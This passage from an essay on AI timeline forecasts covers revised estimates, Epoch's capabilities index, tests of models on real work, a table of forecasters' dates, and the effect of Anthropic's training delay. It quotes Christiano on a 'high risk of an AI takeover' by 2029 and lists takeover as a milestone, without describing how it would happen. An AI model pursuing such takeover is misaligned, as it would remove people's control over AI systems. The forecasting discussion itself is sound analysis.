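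He raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The year before, after GPT-5, he had roughly halved his estimate of the chance of full automation within three years.

The post gives no new estimate for powerful AI by early 2027. In November 2025, however, Greenblatt said he would raise his estimate from 6% to about 15%, and put the chance by the start of 2031 at 50%, if by June 2026 engineers were three times as fast and AI usually completed tasks of several weeks. The June results were mixed, so by his own rule his estimate for early 2027 should have stayed below 15%. It should now be lower still, because the later checkpoints were missed and less than seven months remain until his cutoff.

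### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many benchmarks, so it doesn't have METR's problem of running out of long tasks. The research group Epoch AI reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this one release added more than four months of progress at that rate.

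METR used a version of this index to measure Anthropic's acceleration, and on that version the recent trend is 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found another explanation that fits almost as well: Anthropic may have made a large one-time gain when it introduced its larger Mythos models, and then continued at 1.63 times the old pace. Which explanation is right matters for any forecast that extends the trend, because a company can't repeat the one-time gain without building another, larger kind of model.

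A single score also hides differences between subjects. When GPT-6 Astra took the lead earlier in the fall with a score of 166, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that it scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. The index shows that AI is improving faster than before, but it doesn't show how far AI is from a country of geniuses, because no score corresponds to one.

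### Real work

Epoch also tested models on its own employees' work. In February, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his tasks over to AI, which failed all of them. He predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch then tested models on a larger set of its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade a person. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

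Stronger models arrived within weeks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch's own benchmark index.

Amodei's definition requires AI to do remote work better than the most capable people, and an AI that can't yet replace an employee at Epoch is far below that. However, Epoch is one small research group and doesn't represent the whole economy, and going from failing every task to 65% in eight months would be very fast if the two sets of tasks were equally hard.

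Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew a much harsher conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google published on their own AI use. He estimated METR's horizons for the newest models and compared them with the length of research tasks AI completes inside the companies. At 80% success, the METR-style estimate was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

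Greenblatt had estimated in the spring that the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work at AI companies was a factor of two or three, and wasn't growing quickly. Part of the disagreement comes from Naam's method. METR could no longer measure its horizons directly, so he had to extrapolate them from benchmark scores, and any error in the extrapolation affects his ratio. But his factor of 33 is about five doublings. Even if it is four times too high, three doublings remain, and at four months each, AI in real offices is a year behind AI on METR's tests.

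This also explains why views of *AI 2027* differ so much. Mowshowitz, looking at the pace of research, considers the world several months ahead of the scenario. Naam looks at how long a task AI can reliably finish, and calculates that the scenario overstates what AI does at OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100. Amodei's forecast depends on both, because fast research brings the country of geniuses closer only if it produces models that can do long, messy jobs.

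### What other people forecast in 2026

Patel, who had pressed Amodei to explain why AI wasn't ten years away, changed his mind in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. His new view is therefore less independent of Amodei's argument than it looks, because both assume that success in subjects where answers can be checked will spread to the rest.

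Two weeks later, Ege Erdil disagreed with the forecast on Patel's podcast. His median for full automation is 2040, though he puts the chance of an explosive speed-up before 2029 at about 20%.

AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved toward Amodei's forecast in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. Greenblatt's post gives dates for later milestones and compares them with those of METR researcher Cotra. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

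| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2026 | Country of geniuses | Even odds by February 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Spring 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Median of mid-2028 |
| Cotra, quoted by Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | AI contributes more to AI research than people do | Median of early 2030 |
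| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Spring 2026 | AI contributes more to AI research than people do | Median of early 2031 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Spring 2026 | AI beats top experts at all important research that they can do remotely | Median of about 2034 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
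| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" by November 2029 |

Greenblatt's second milestone and Patel's are the closest to Amodei's. Patel, who interviewed Amodei, now gives a date only a year or two later than Amodei's, while Greenblatt's date in the spring was still at least five years later. Kokotajlo's milestone is much easier to reach than a country of geniuses, and his date for it falls inside Amodei's window, so he presumably expected the country of geniuses somewhat later than Amodei did. Erdil's milestone may be harder than Amodei's if full automation includes physical work. Christiano's milestone is a different kind of event, but an AI that could take over the world by 2029 would need abilities not far from those Amodei describes.

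Subtracting Greenblatt's median dates for the two milestones in the table overstates the time he expects between them. The medians are about three and a half years apart, but he expects the second milestone about 1.75 years after the first. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, and those chances add up and push the later median further out. If AI research reaches the first milestone in 2028, he would expect the second well before 2034.

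The spring forecasts also predate METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled. According to Mowshowitz, that finding led many people to expect AI sooner. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Opinion therefore moved closer to Amodei's forecast during 2026, but most of these forecasters still expected his milestone later than he did.

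### What a deliberate delay does to the dates

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project modeled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The effect can be that small because only the large training run has to wait. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, so the model it starts in January should benefit from six more weeks of research. Other companies lose no time. A delay has much more effect if it stops research as well as training, and if every leading company takes part.

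The earlier calculation with a three-year median shows how much each kind of delay matters to Amodei's forecast. Suppose that all progress stops for some time before February 2029:

| Time lost | Chance of a country of geniuses by February 2029 |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Three days | 49.9% |
| Six weeks | 49% |
| One year | 37% |
| Two years | 21% |

Anthropic's delay therefore does not excuse Amodei if his forecast fails, though a year's halt across the industry would. The other forecasters would need the same allowance for such a halt. Greenblatt's dates, for example, account for ordinary regulation but mostly not for aggressive government efforts to slow AI down.
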